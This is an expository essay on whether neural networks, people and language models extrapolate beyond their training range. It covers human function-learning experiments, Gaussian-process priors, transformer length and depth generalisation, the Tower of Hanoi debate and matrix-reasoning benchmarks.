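The squaring network is right if the true function is x². Suppose instead that it is the Huber function, which statisticians use to make extreme errors count for less. This function equals x² near zero and continues as a straight line further out. If the straight line starts at 2, the function's value at 10 is 36. The ReLU network is then right and the squaring network is wrong, although the training data are identical in both cases. No design can be right for both functions, so whether a network extrapolates correctly depends on the task.

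Success outside the training range therefore depends on an inductive bias that matches the task. Xu and colleagues write that choosing one takes expertise or an extensive search through possible designs. A search is difficult because a graph network that adds can do nearly as well on the usual test set as one that takes the minimum. To tell them apart, researchers need examples from outside the range, or a reason to prefer one design before seeing such examples.

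Xu and colleagues also suggest that a network can get the bias from pretraining, without anyone designing it by hand. Training first on a large amount of other data can give the network features that remain useful beyond the range of the task's own examples, or that make unfamiliar inputs resemble familiar ones. It might learn a useful version of "square" or "minimum" from one dataset and apply it to another. But an input outside the range of the task's examples may then be well inside the range of all the data the network was trained on.

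## How people and language models continue a curve

The argument against neural networks assumes that people do better outside the range of their experience. Psychologists have tested this for curves in function-learning experiments, where a person sees pairs of magnitudes from a limited range, such as doses and their effects, and then predicts the effects of doses outside it. J. D. Carroll began this line of work in 1963. According to Schulz (2019), in *Précis for "Towards a unifying theory of generalization"*, Carroll wanted to show that people do more than repeat their response to the most similar thing they have met. If they did only that, they would never give an answer outside the range of answers they had learned.

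### Doses between 30 and 70

In *Extrapolation* (1997), DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel taught 108 students how an unknown substance affects arousal. On each of 200 training trials, a horizontal bar showed a dose between 30 and 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. The student set a second bar, on a scale from 0 to 250, to predict the level of arousal, and a third bar then showed the correct level. The students then made 45 predictions without feedback, 15 each for new doses below 30, between 30 and 70, and above 70.

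Each student learned one of three relationships: a linear one, y = 2.2x + 30; a quadratic one, y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12, which rises to a peak at a dose of 50 and then falls; or an exponential curve that rises ever more slowly towards 200. The average error was 2.4 units by the end of training and 3.2 units for new doses between 30 and 70. Errors were larger outside that range, but the students' answers still followed the general shape of each relationship and went far beyond the levels they had learned.

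On average, the predictions were too low for the line and too high for both curves, at both ends of the scale. For the quadratic relationship, the levels in training ran only from about 177 to 210.

| Quadratic relationship | Dose 1 | Dose 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct level | 10 | 10 |
| Average answer of the 29 students who extrapolated at both ends | 63 | 81 |
| Straight line with the slope at the edge of the training range | 80 | 80 |
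| Nearest level in training | 177 | 177 |

These averages are much closer to a straight continuation, like that of a ReLU network, than to the parabola. But individual students varied widely. Of the 36 who learned this relationship, some followed the parabola closely, five extrapolated only at low doses, and two just repeated levels from training. Their answers between 30 and 70 had not revealed these differences. People who have learned the same data equally well can therefore continue it differently, as networks with different inductive biases do.

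Students who saw 8 different doses many times each extrapolated about as well as students who saw 50 doses a few times each. In a second experiment, 24 students learned about a plant hormone and plant height. DeLosh and colleagues told them only to learn each pair, without mentioning any relationship, and the results for the quadratic were almost the same.

### Storing examples and extending the slope

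DeLosh and colleagues compared the students' answers with four models. One fits a polynomial to the training pairs. When the pairs lie on a line, it continues the line exactly, so it cannot explain why the students' predictions were too low. A version that uses logarithms did make errors, but they didn't match the students'.

An associative network failed in the opposite way. It had an input unit for every half-unit of dose and an output unit for every level of arousal. A dose activates its own input unit and, more weakly, the neighbouring ones. Training strengthens the connections from these units to the output units around the correct level. The network's answer is an average of all the levels, weighted by how active their units are. Training strengthens only connections to levels near those in the training set, so the answer for a dose of 1 stays near those levels. DeLosh and colleagues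 varied the spread of activation by a factor of 1,000, and no setting produced much extrapolation.

Their remedy was a model called EXAM, which stores examples in a similar way but answers differently. It finds the stored dose xᵢ closest to the new dose x, retrieves the levels for xᵢ and its neighbours, and calculates

y = yᵢ + (slope between the neighbours) × (x − xᵢ).

In the group that saw eight doses, the lowest two were 30.5 and 36, with quadratic levels of 178.3 and 193.7. A straight line through these two points has a slope of about 2.79, so at a dose of 1 it gives a level of 178.3 − 2.79 × 29.5, or about 96.

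Both curves in the experiment bend downwards, so a straight continuation lies above them at both ends, which explains why the students' predictions were too high. DeLosh and colleagues chose the model's settings using only the students' answers during training, so it matched their later answers without being fitted to them.

EXAM is a less convincing explanation for the line. It gives answers that are too low only if it has not fully learned the levels at the edge of the training range, and it no longer did so when the same settings had to fit all three relationships. The response bar may have contributed to the students' low predictions at high doses. The correct level for a dose of 99 was 248 and the bar ended at 250, so they had almost no room to guess too high. But the bar can't explain their low predictions at low doses.

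These students did not show the kind of universal that Marcus had in mind, since someone who had learned "multiply by 2.2 and add 30" would have been as accurate at a dose of 90 as at 60. But the experiment is not evidence for networks without built-in operations either, because EXAM succeeds by using an operation that its designers supplied, which works on any dose. The task also called for quick estimates, and many of the students could probably have found the formula for the line with pencil and paper.

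### A preference for rising straight lines

Other experiments suggest that people expect straight lines, and rising ones in particular. *A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) reviews this evidence. People learn rising lines more easily than falling ones, and lines more easily than most curves. Relationships that change direction are harder for them, and cyclic ones are the hardest. When asked to suggest a relationship without seeing data, they tend to suggest a linear one. When they extrapolate, they also tend to favour lines that pass through zero. This may be why DeLosh and colleagues' students gave low answers at small doses, since the true line was at 30 when the dose was zero.

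The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that Michael Kalish and two colleagues published in 2007. Each person in a chain learned from a set of points and then made predictions, which became the training data for the next person. People's answers reflected both the data and their own expectations, so the original data had less influence as the chain grew. Some chains began with a rising line, others with a falling line, a U-shape or random points. Nearly all moved towards the line y = x, although falling lines lasted longer than U-shapes or random points.

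Byun (1995), in *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, found that people tended to fall back on prior knowledge of the subject when they extrapolated, even after learning the training function very well. The preference for straight lines also has exceptions. Lucas and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Lewis Bott and Evan Heit in which people extrapolated non-linear relationships, something EXAM cannot do.

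### Extrapolation from a prior over functions

Bayesian statistics can describe such expectations exactly. It starts from a prior, which gives each possible function a probability before any data arrive, and raises the probability of the functions that fit the data. *Modeling human function learning with Gaussian processes* (Griffiths, Lucas and colleagues, 2008) applied this idea to human learners, and Lucas and colleagues developed it further. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions in which a formula called a kernel specifies how strongly a function's values at two inputs, x and x′, vary together.

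One common kernel is e^(−(x−x′)²). It gives nearby inputs similar outputs, but the correlation falls from about 0.37 at a distance of 1 to about 0.0001 at a distance of 3. Far from the data, the prediction returns to the prior average, much as Kang and colleagues' networks revert to a constant. Another kernel is 1 + xx′, which describes straight lines with random slopes and intercepts. With this kernel, outputs stay correlated even when the inputs are far apart, so a few points are enough to fix the prediction everywhere. Lucas and colleagues use kernels to reconcile two older theories, because a kernel can be read either as a measure of similarity between inputs or as a set of rules with probabilities attached, and both readings give the same predictions.

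Their model combines four kinds of function: rising lines, falling lines, quadratics and other smooth curves. It gives them prior probabilities in the ratio 8 : 1 : 0.1 : 0.01, so rising lines start out 80 times as probable as quadratics. Suppose that the quadratics explain the data 400 times as well. They are then five times as probable as the rising lines. If the quadratics predict 10 for some distant input and the rising lines predict 190, the combined prediction, ignoring the other two kinds, is

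5/6 × 10 + 1/6 × 190 = 40.

A person could therefore learn that a relationship is probably quadratic and still give an answer that leans towards a straight line.

Lucas and colleagues compared their model's predictions with the average answers of DeLosh and colleagues' students. For the quadratic, the correlation was only 0.51, compared with 0.96 for EXAM. It rose to 0.96 when they let the model assign different points to different relationships, for example by treating the left and right sides of a parabola as two lines. They had independent reasons for this change, including an earlier experiment in which firefighters learned two different relationships between wind and the spread of a fire, depending on the type of fire. For the linear task, every model scored above 0.98, but this is weak evidence, because a correlation stays high even if every prediction is too low by the same amount.

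The prior also partly describes the behaviour it is meant to explain, because its 8:1 ratio of rising to falling lines comes from the chain experiment. Lucas and colleagues admit they cannot be certain that this ratio reflects how common such relationships are in the world, though they note that many everyday physical relationships are roughly linear. Li (2023) points out that the advantage of a Gaussian process is that it makes a learner's expectations about functions explicit.

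On this account, people depend on a matching bias just as networks do. People may have the advantage of knowing when they are guessing. Yousefzadeh and Mollick cite experiments in which people were less confident about extrapolations than about interpolations, and their confidence was related to whether they were right. The predictions of a Gaussian process with the first kernel also become less certain far from its data.

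### Dense sampling instead of extrapolation

In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue that brains may seldom need to extrapolate. In their view, the brain works like a very large network that fits an enormous number of examples without finding simple rules behind them. A cubic millimetre of human cortex has about 50,000 nerve cells with about 6,000 adjustable connections each, or 300 million connections. If a brain's experience covers the world densely enough, nearly everything new falls between things it has already met, in what they call the interpolation zone.

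They accept that only a model with the right formula can continue a parabola from a narrow range of data. But they think little in the natural world follows one simple formula throughout, so extrapolation from narrow data would often fail anyway. Their main example is a face-recognition network trained on 200 million images of 8 million people, which also recognises people who were not in its training set. They expect the network would do worse on East Asian faces if its training set contained only Western ones. People are also worse at recognising faces from groups they have rarely seen, which supports the comparison.

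The function-learning experiments are harder to fit into this account. DeLosh and colleagues' students saw no examples below 30 or above 70, and seeing more doses between 30 and 70 made no difference. Hasson and colleagues could reply that the students had learned from a lifetime of experience with related magnitudes to expect rising lines. This is plausible, but such experience supplies a kind of function, not examples close to the new dose. Calling the use of a familiar kind of function "interpolation" would be open to the same objection as Dietterich's view.

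The amount of data is another problem. Hasson and colleagues cite an estimate that people know roughly 5,000 faces, far fewer than the 8 million in the network's training set. They predict that a network trained on 5,000 people would perform more like a human, but do not report testing this. They also concede that such models still fall short on some high-level cognitive tasks. Their account is therefore more persuasive for perception, where people have had dense experience, than for reasoning.

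### Two points in a prompt

Researchers can give a language model a similar task by writing a few points into its prompt and asking for the value at another input. The model can then learn about the function only from the prompt. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, gave a model two points with x between −5 and 5 and asked for values at 40 inputs between 10 and 10,000, each in a separate prompt. They used three linear functions and three bell-shaped Gaussian ones. The prompt named the type of function, and the model had to answer with only a number, without reasoning step by step.

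The model correctly gave answers close to zero for the Gaussian functions, and its answers for the linear functions broadly followed the true line. Lei and Cooper conclude that the model's predictions are not restricted to the familiar range of small numbers, but they plot the results for only six functions and give no error figures for this test.

The linear half of the test is more demanding than the Gaussian half. Two points do not determine the height, centre and width of a bell curve, but nearly every such curve is close to zero far from its centre. A model could therefore get the Gaussian answers right from the word "Gaussian" alone. For a line, the model needs the points: if they are (−2, 1) and (3, 11), the line is y = 2x + 5 and the value at 10,000 is 20,005. To get near this number, the model has to do something equivalent to this calculation. But unlike the students, it does not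 have to discover that the relationship is linear.

In other experiments in the paper, with inputs between −5 and 5, a hint naming the correct type of function made the predictions more accurate, and one naming a wrong type made them less accurate. Lei and Cooper therefore say that the wording of a prompt acts like a prior. The models also have biases of their own, since even with no hint and no points, their numerical answers often formed regular patterns, such as straight or steadily rising lines. In some cases a model's predictions rose in an almost straight line, but the model answered "unclear" when asked to describe the trend. Its numerical answers therefore did not depend on the model being able to state a rule, and neither do those of EXAM.

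Whether any of this is extrapolation depends on which data count as the training data. An input of 10,000 is 2,000 times the upper limit for the two points given in the prompt, but it may not be unusual relative to the pretraining data. Textbooks and websites contain many linear equations, numbers in the thousands, and explanations that a bell curve falls towards zero. The model may have learned from these how to continue a line, in which case it needs the prompt only to identify which line. People seem to use a lifetime of experience in a similar way, but a language model's developers could in principle search its training text.

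One of Lei and Cooper's experiments separates the two sources of information a little better. They used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to search for the best point of the Branin function, a standard test problem for optimisation programs. The prompt called it only an unknown function. GPT-4o did better than a Gaussian process when it predicted each value separately. This advantage disappeared when Lei and Cooper moved the function's best points but kept its general shape, and chose starting points with values similar to the original ones. This suggests that GPT-4o had relied on familiarity with the published function, though the task was to search within a fixed region, not to extrapolate beyond it.

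Lei and Cooper compare prompts and models with each other, not with people. DeLosh and colleagues' quadratic task would allow a direct comparison between people and models. A researcher could give a language model the same doses between 30 and 70, without naming the type of function, and ask about a dose of 1. An answer near 10 would continue the parabola, one near 80 would extend the slope at 30 in a straight line, and one near 177 would repeat the nearest example. She would need to change the numbers first, because the original formula was published in 1997 and may be in the pretraining text.

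## Problems longer or deeper than those trained on

Length generalisation is success on inputs longer than any in the training set, such as adding two 100-digit numbers after training on sums of numbers with up to 20 digits. Depth generalisation is success on problems that need more reasoning steps than any in the training set. Length and number of steps each have a largest value in the training set, so "outside the training range" means the same here as for weights on a spring.

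A problem's length and its depth, the number of steps needed to solve it, often increase together, but not always. Irrelevant sentences make a word problem longer without adding any steps. Similarly, Xu and colleagues tested their graph networks on larger graphs that needed no extra steps. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks on three pegs, takes a few lines to state whether the solution has 7 moves or 1,023.

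### Why 100 digits are harder than 20

At each position in a text, a transformer uses an operation called attention to score the current token and all earlier ones for relevance. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, then takes a weighted average of the numbers that represent those tokens.

Suppose a transformer reads an addition problem one digit at a time and writes the answer the same way. For each digit of the answer, it has to find the two digits in the matching column, add them, and add any carry from the column to the right.

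The network needs each digit's position to find a column, so most designs add a position code, a list of numbers marking the place, to each token. In the simplest design, the network learns a separate code for every place. A 20-digit sum with its answer fills about 63 places, and a 100-digit sum about 303. If training stops at 20-digit sums, the codes for places 64 to 303 keep their random starting values, like the weights from the last digit in Marcus's experiment.

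Attention also becomes less focused as the input grows. Suppose the right digit always scores 5 points more than any other token. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the scores, so that digit gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of any other token. When the model begins its answer to a 20-digit sum, there are 41 other tokens, and the right digit gets about 78 per cent of the total weight. In a 100-digit sum there are 201 others, and its share falls to about 42 per cent. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) counters this in its theoretical model of a transformer by multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the input's length.

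The network may also have learned a shortcut instead of the full carrying procedure. In the usual order, the model writes the leftmost digit first, but that digit can depend on the rightmost column. For example, 4,999 + 5,000 is 9,999, but 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000. A carry passes through a column only if the column's two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten with random digits. A procedure that checks only the next three columns therefore gets fewer than 2 per cent of random 20-digit sums wrong, so training does little to replace it with a better one. The same procedure can fail on nearly 10 per cent of random 100-digit sums, and on any sum designed to have a long carry.

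Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, removed the first of these causes, untrained position codes. They filled the model's input with several problems at a time and shifted them to random places, so that training reached every code. The model still failed completely at addition on inputs five or more tokens longer than the training examples, so untrained codes cannot be the only cause.

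### Getting longer sums right

Addition becomes easier if the model writes the answer from right to left, because each digit then depends only on its own column and the carry from the previous column. Zhou and colleagues combined this with index hints, letters marking the columns, so that 54 + 37 becomes "a5b4 + a3b7". They tested the models on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carry. Most training runs with reversed answers reached perfect accuracy once the training numbers went beyond 40 digits, while none generalised with answers in the usual order.

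They then changed the training set for the usual order so that long carries were as common as short ones, and the models did generalise to longer sums with long carries. The answer format had not changed, so the earlier failure had come from a shortcut that random sums allowed.

Index hints double the length of the answer, and their success can depend on the random starting weights. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) instead put each digit's column into its position code. Their code, called Abacus, gives the digit's position counted from the start of its number. They wrote all numbers in reverse, so digits in the same column share a code. During training they started the count at a random value between 1 and 100, so numbers of up to 20 digits were enough to train about 120 codes.

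A standard transformer with Abacus codes got 92.9 per cent of sums with 21 to 100 digits exactly right. The best version, which also used some of its layers twice and fed the input back in at every layer, got 99.1 per cent.

Whether this is extrapolation depends on what we measure. The network has seen every code in a 100-digit sum during training, and McLeish and colleagues concede that the scheme cannot go beyond the codes it has trained. The designers therefore brought the task of finding the right column inside the training range. But the network must also add and carry correctly across 100 columns, which is outside that range because it handled no more than about 20 in training.

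Abacus codes help much less when problems grow in some way other than the length of their numbers. McLeish and colleagues also trained models to sort lists of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each. With Abacus codes, accuracy was 69 per cent when the numbers had up to 30 digits, but only 10 per cent when the lists had up to 30 numbers, and under 3 per cent when both increased.

Some tasks need more steps in a row as the input grows, but an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers. One such task is parity, deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The natural procedure is to go through the string and change the answer at every 1. If the model writes down the current answer each time, each new token requires only one more step. Without written steps, Zhou and colleagues' models did no better than chance on slightly longer strings. With them, most runs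 were perfect on strings of length 50 after training on lengths above 35. The written steps have to suit the transformer. Models could already find the most common letter in strings longer than those they were trained on, but a poorly chosen set of written steps made them worse at it.

In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) run the same block of layers repeatedly on its own output, using n rounds for the parity of n digits and n + 1 for adding two n-digit numbers. They train the network on the final answer and the number of rounds, but no intermediate results. The same block must work for problems that take six rounds and for those that take seven, which encourages it to learn a step that works in any round. A longer problem then gets more rounds. Fan and colleagues report better length generalisation than with their baseline methods, but the training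 data must include the right number of rounds for each problem.

A model can also extend its own training range. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained a small transformer on two million addition problems with numbers of up to 16 digits, written in reverse. It could then solve most 17-digit problems, so they had it answer 50,000 of them and added its answers to the training set. They repeated this with 18 digits, then 19, and so on. Accuracy remained nearly perfect up to 100 digits, although they had supplied correct answers only for numbers of up to 16 digits. The same method extended copying from strings of 10 digits to strings of more than 120.

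By the end of training, 100-digit sums are no longer outside the training range. The network extrapolates by only one digit at a time and then trains on its own answers, so many small extrapolations add up to a large one. This works only while nearly all the answers are right, because wrong ones cause more errors in the next round. The method failed on multiplication and on finding paths through mazes for this reason, until Lee and colleagues filtered the answers by length and by majority vote.

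### Which procedures carry over to longer inputs

Zhou and colleagues also proposed a way to predict which tasks need no such help. They used RASP-L, a restricted programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one layer of a transformer. It has no loops, and a program may compare two positions or move to the next one, but it may not calculate with positions, for example to find the middle of the input. Their conjecture is that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

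1. A single transformer could perform the task at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program describes how.
3. The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths.

The third condition addresses the same problem as the example of two functions that pass through the same four points. If the network would otherwise prefer the wrong continuation, the training data must rule it out. Zhou and colleagues trained models to count from one number to another. The models generalised well to sequences twice as long as those in training, but not when every training sequence had the same length.

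The second condition allows one kind of string copying and excludes another, although people would hardly regard the two as separate tasks. If all the letters are different, as in "c a d b", the model can find its last letter in the original string and write the one that follows, which works at any length. In "a b a a b", the letter "a" is sometimes followed by "b" and sometimes by "a", so the model has to keep track of positions. Models trained on strings of up to 40 different letters copied strings of 50 perfectly, but models failed to generalise when the strings used only two letters.

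The conjecture is hard to refute, because failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists. Huang and colleagues therefore used a precisely defined language, C-RASP. Its programs count how many earlier positions meet some condition, then add, subtract or compare the counts. For instance, to check whether a string contains "ab", a program marks every "b" that directly follows an "a", counts the marks and tests whether there is at least one.

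They proved that if a C-RASP program with suitably limited use of positions exists for a task, an idealised form of training will eventually find a solution that generalises. For each length n, this training picks a transformer that is correct on every input up to length n/2 and is almost as simple as possible, by a measure that includes the number of layers and the size of certain weights. From some n onwards, the chosen transformer is also correct on every input up to length n. This happens because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many procedures. Each wrong procedure makes its first mistake at some length and is excluded once the training inputs include that length, so eventually only correct procedures are left.

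To show that other tasks have no such program, Huang and colleagues cut an input of 2N symbols in half. For any procedure covered by the theorem, all the information about the first half needed to process the second fits into C log N bits, where C does not depend on N. Copying an arbitrary string of N zeros and ones requires N bits. N grows much faster than log N (for N = 1,000, the logarithm to base 2 is about 10), so a long enough string will not fit, whatever C is. A similar argument rules out a program for adding n-digit numbers.

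The theorem does not contradict the successes with addition, because index hints change the task and the theorem does not cover Abacus position codes. It also does not rule out success at a particular longer length.

The predictions held up well in experiments. Huang and colleagues trained transformers to predict which symbols could come next in strings from 17 standard sets, using strings of up to 50 symbols for training and 101 to 150 for testing. The transformers generalised for the 13 sets that had a C-RASP program and failed for the four that provably had none. One of the four consists of strings of a, b and e in which the last letter other than e is b, so recognising it only requires remembering one letter. LSTMs, which are more elaborate recurrent networks than Elman's, had done well on all 17 sets in earlier tests. The failures are therefore specific to transformers and do not show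 that neural networks in general cannot extrapolate. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) found the same division with training lengths up to 200 and test lengths up to 500.

The original theorem doesn't say how long the training inputs must be. Izzo, Nichani and Lee derived the first bounds in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*. For a restricted class of two-layer programs, *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) proves that a training length of T raised to a power proportional to K is enough if the programs' numbers are no larger than T and they use at most K attention operations. Lin, Bergsträßer and colleagues asked in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* whether such a bound can be computed for C-RASP in general. According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), no algorithm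 can compute a sufficient training length for every C-RASP program. The paper still calls C-RASP the most predictive account available. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension to growing vocabularies, whose guarantee again assumes idealised training instead of gradient descent.

### Training on 10 operations and testing on 20

These experiments mostly vary length. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, varied depth and controlled all of their model's training data. A program generated word problems about zoos, schools and film festivals, each with a known number of arithmetic operations. In a short problem, the model might have to find the total number of lions and elephants, given the number of lions and the fact that there are five more elephants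 than lions. A solution counted as correct only if every required step and the final answer were right.

Zhang and colleagues pretrained a small model, with 100 million weights, on 10 billion tokens of problems and their solutions. Each problem took 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts at each new problem, the model solved nearly all of those in this range at least once, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20.

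They then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program rewards the correct ones, and training makes similar solutions more likely. They used about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges.

| Operations in the reinforcement-learning problems | Effect |
|---|---|
| 7–10 | rewards levelled off early |
| 9–12 | rewards rose substantially |
| 11–14 | rewards rose substantially, and the model solved more problems with 11–14 and with 15–20 operations |
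| 17–20 | rewards levelled off early |

Reinforcement learning on any range of problems made the model more likely to solve problems with 2 to 10 operations in a single attempt, but did not increase the share of them that it solved at least once in 128 attempts. That share did increase for deeper problems, by up to 42 per cent when reinforcement learning used problems just beyond the pretraining range.

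Difficulty matters because of how the model is rewarded. If every attempt succeeds, the rewards don't distinguish better solutions from worse ones. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and makes six attempts per problem, only about six problems in 1,000 produce any reward.

Zhang and colleagues define extrapolation as success on problems deeper than those in any phase of training. The gain on problems with 15 to 20 operations therefore counts as extrapolation, since these go up to six operations beyond the deepest in training and up to twice the pretraining limit. The gain on 11 to 14 operations does not count for a model already trained on such problems.

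The gain also depended on pretraining. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of the deepest problems in the pretraining data. When it was 20 per cent, reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised the share of 15- to 20-operation problems solved within 128 attempts by more than 22 percentage points. Gains were smaller when pretraining contained almost none of the deepest problems or a great many. Reinforcement learning also carried skills over to a new kind of story when simple problems of that kind made up 1 per cent of pretraining, but not when they made up 0.1 per cent or less.

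Mid-training is a phase between pretraining and reinforcement learning that continues next-token training on more specialised data. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, four fifths of this data consisted of problems with 11 to 14 operations. To compare mid-training and reinforcement learning fairly, they counted one reinforcement-learning problem as using as much compute as mid-training on 20,480 tokens.

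The model was most reliable on problems with 11 to 14 operations when most of the budget went to mid-training, and on those with 15 to 20 when 80 per cent went to reinforcement learning. On the longer problems, combining mid-training with reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 per cent. With larger budgets, however, reinforcement learning alone solved the most of these longer problems within 128 attempts.

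Zhang and colleagues use their results to explain a disagreement about reinforcement learning. Researchers who found that it only makes existing abilities more reliable had mostly tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers well. Those who found new abilities had used artificial tasks that pretraining covers poorly. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one small model and one family of problems.

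Their measure also cannot fully distinguish a new ability from a rare one that has become common. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has only a 12 per cent chance of solving it in 128 attempts. Even a large gain could come from carrying out familiar steps more reliably. A model that gets each step right 70 per cent of the time would get an 18-step solution right about once in 600 attempts, while one that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time would do so about once in seven.

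### When small errors add up

If each step is correct with probability p, and errors are independent and never corrected, the chance that all n steps are correct is pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 255 steps | 1,023 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 77% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

A model with 99 per cent accuracy per step does well on problems of 20 steps and badly on problems of 100, even if the hundredth step is no harder for it than the first. This accumulated error needs a different explanation from a failure to extrapolate, in which accuracy per step falls beyond the training range.

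Final scores alone cannot show whether accuracy falls on longer problems because errors accumulate or because the model fails to extrapolate. Researchers have to take the solutions that are still correct after each step and measure what fraction go wrong at the next one. If this error rate stays constant, accumulated error explains the decline, but if it rises once the solution is longer than any in training, the model is failing to extrapolate. Both can happen together, since attention becomes less focused as the text gets longer, which can raise the error rate.

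### The Tower of Hanoi

This distinction matters for *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the Apple study that Marcus discussed as a knockout blow. It tested step-by-step reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks has 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

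The models began to fail on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with seven and eight disks, which need 127 and 255 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that the original study interpreted this as a breakdown in multi-step reasoning, and that the models wrote much less once the puzzles became too large for them.

*The Illusion of Thinking* argues that the models had not simply run out of space for their answers, because the first wrong move came early. It came at around move 40 with eight disks, and usually within the first 100 of roughly 1,000 moves with about ten disks. This answers the objection about space well, but accumulated error would also produce early mistakes. With an error rate of 1 per cent per move, half of all attempts go wrong within 69 moves, however long the full solution is. And because each extra disk doubles the number of moves, a constant error rate can look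 like a sudden collapse when accuracy is plotted against the number of disks.

However, a constant error rate does not fit all the figures. A first mistake at around move 40 suggests a rate of about 1 in 40. At that rate, the models would have failed more than half of the five-disk puzzles, which need only 31 moves, but the collapse began at seven disks. The error rate therefore probably rose with the number of disks. A constant rate also does not explain why the models wrote less on the largest puzzles. The evidence suggests that accumulated error was not the only cause, but the figures are too rough to show how much other causes contributed. Seven disks may also have been within the training range, since the puzzle and its solutions are widely published.

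*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. It reports "very high accuracy" but gives no exact figures and calls the test preliminary. A correct program generates all 32,767 moves, so these models could state a rule that works at any size. But the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could recall, and the computer running it makes the moves. So the test is evidence against the claim that the models lacked the procedure, but not evidence that they could carry it out themselves over thousands of steps.

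The reply also argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule. In Blocks World, where the player rearranges stacks of blocks, solutions are much shorter, but there are many possible moves at each step and the shortest solution is hard to find. This may be why models could make more than 100 correct moves in one puzzle and fail at another with a much shorter solution. By the same reasoning, the number of operations is a fair measure of depth only when the steps are about equally hard, as they roughly are in Zhang and colleagues' word problems.

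Small models failed even earlier. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes an attempt at the seven-disk puzzle by Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion weights. After 22 correct moves, its next move put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3, which is illegal. The shortest solution moves the smallest disk on every odd-numbered move, so move 23 also broke a pattern that the model had followed from the start. It continued with illegal moves, and at move 63, the number required for six disks, its output stated that the puzzle was solved.

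These results all concern models from 2025 or earlier, so it is not known whether the models of 2026 also collapse at seven or eight disks. To find out where a newer model fails, and why, researchers would need to measure its error rate per move at each number of disks, without letting it use a program to generate the moves.

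## Abstract reasoning tests with a known training set

A sum has a length and a word problem has a number of steps, but many reasoning problems have no single quantity that a researcher can increase. To decide whether such a problem is outside the training data, she has to specify what is new about it. Suppose a network has learned to complete rows of three pictures. In some rows the number of dots rises, always staying between 1 and 5, and in others the dots get darker. A test problem can then be new in at least four ways:

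1. It has a new value of a familiar attribute, such as a row that rises from 6 dots to 8.
2. It has a new combination of familiar parts, such as a row in which the dots increase in number and also get darker.
3. It follows a new rule, for example that the last picture contains only the dots found in exactly one of the other two.
4. It is a new kind of task, such as finding which of five complete rows contains a mistake.

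Test problems can differ from the training data in different ways, but only a new value lies outside the training range. Researchers have to know what a network was trained on to tell which of these differences it can handle, so most of the experiments below used networks trained entirely on data the researchers generated.

### Matrix puzzles

*Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018) tested networks on puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test from the 1930s. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the network chooses among eight candidates, so random guessing is right 12.5 per cent of the time.

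A program built each puzzle from one to four triples of a relation, an object and an attribute. In the triple "progression, shape, colour", for example, the shapes get steadily darker or lighter. The researchers could leave any of the 29 possible triples, or some of the attribute values, out of the 1.2 million training puzzles. In the interpolation test, they trained on every second shade and size and tested on the ones in between. In the extrapolation test, they trained on the lower half of the scale and tested on the upper half.

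Standard image networks did poorly even on ordinary test puzzles. The best network, which the researchers designed for this task, compares the pictures in pairs and scores each candidate answer.

| New in the test puzzles | Accuracy on unseen puzzles of the training kind | Accuracy on the test puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Only the pictures | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| Shades and sizes between trained ones | 79.0% | 64.4% |
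| Shades and sizes above trained ones | 69.3% | 17.2% |
| Pairs of familiar triples | 63.9% | 41.9% |
| Pairs of familiar attributes | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Triples | 63.4% | 19.0% |
| Any relation on the type of line | 59.5% | 14.4% |
| Any relation on the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% |

Barrett and colleagues warn that the tests differ in difficulty, so the drop within each row is more informative than a comparison between rows. The 12.5 per cent for guessing is also too low a baseline, because a network that saw only the eight candidate answers, without the puzzle, got 22.4 per cent of the ordinary puzzles right by exploiting regularities among the answers. A score of 17 or 19 per cent may therefore involve no reasoning.

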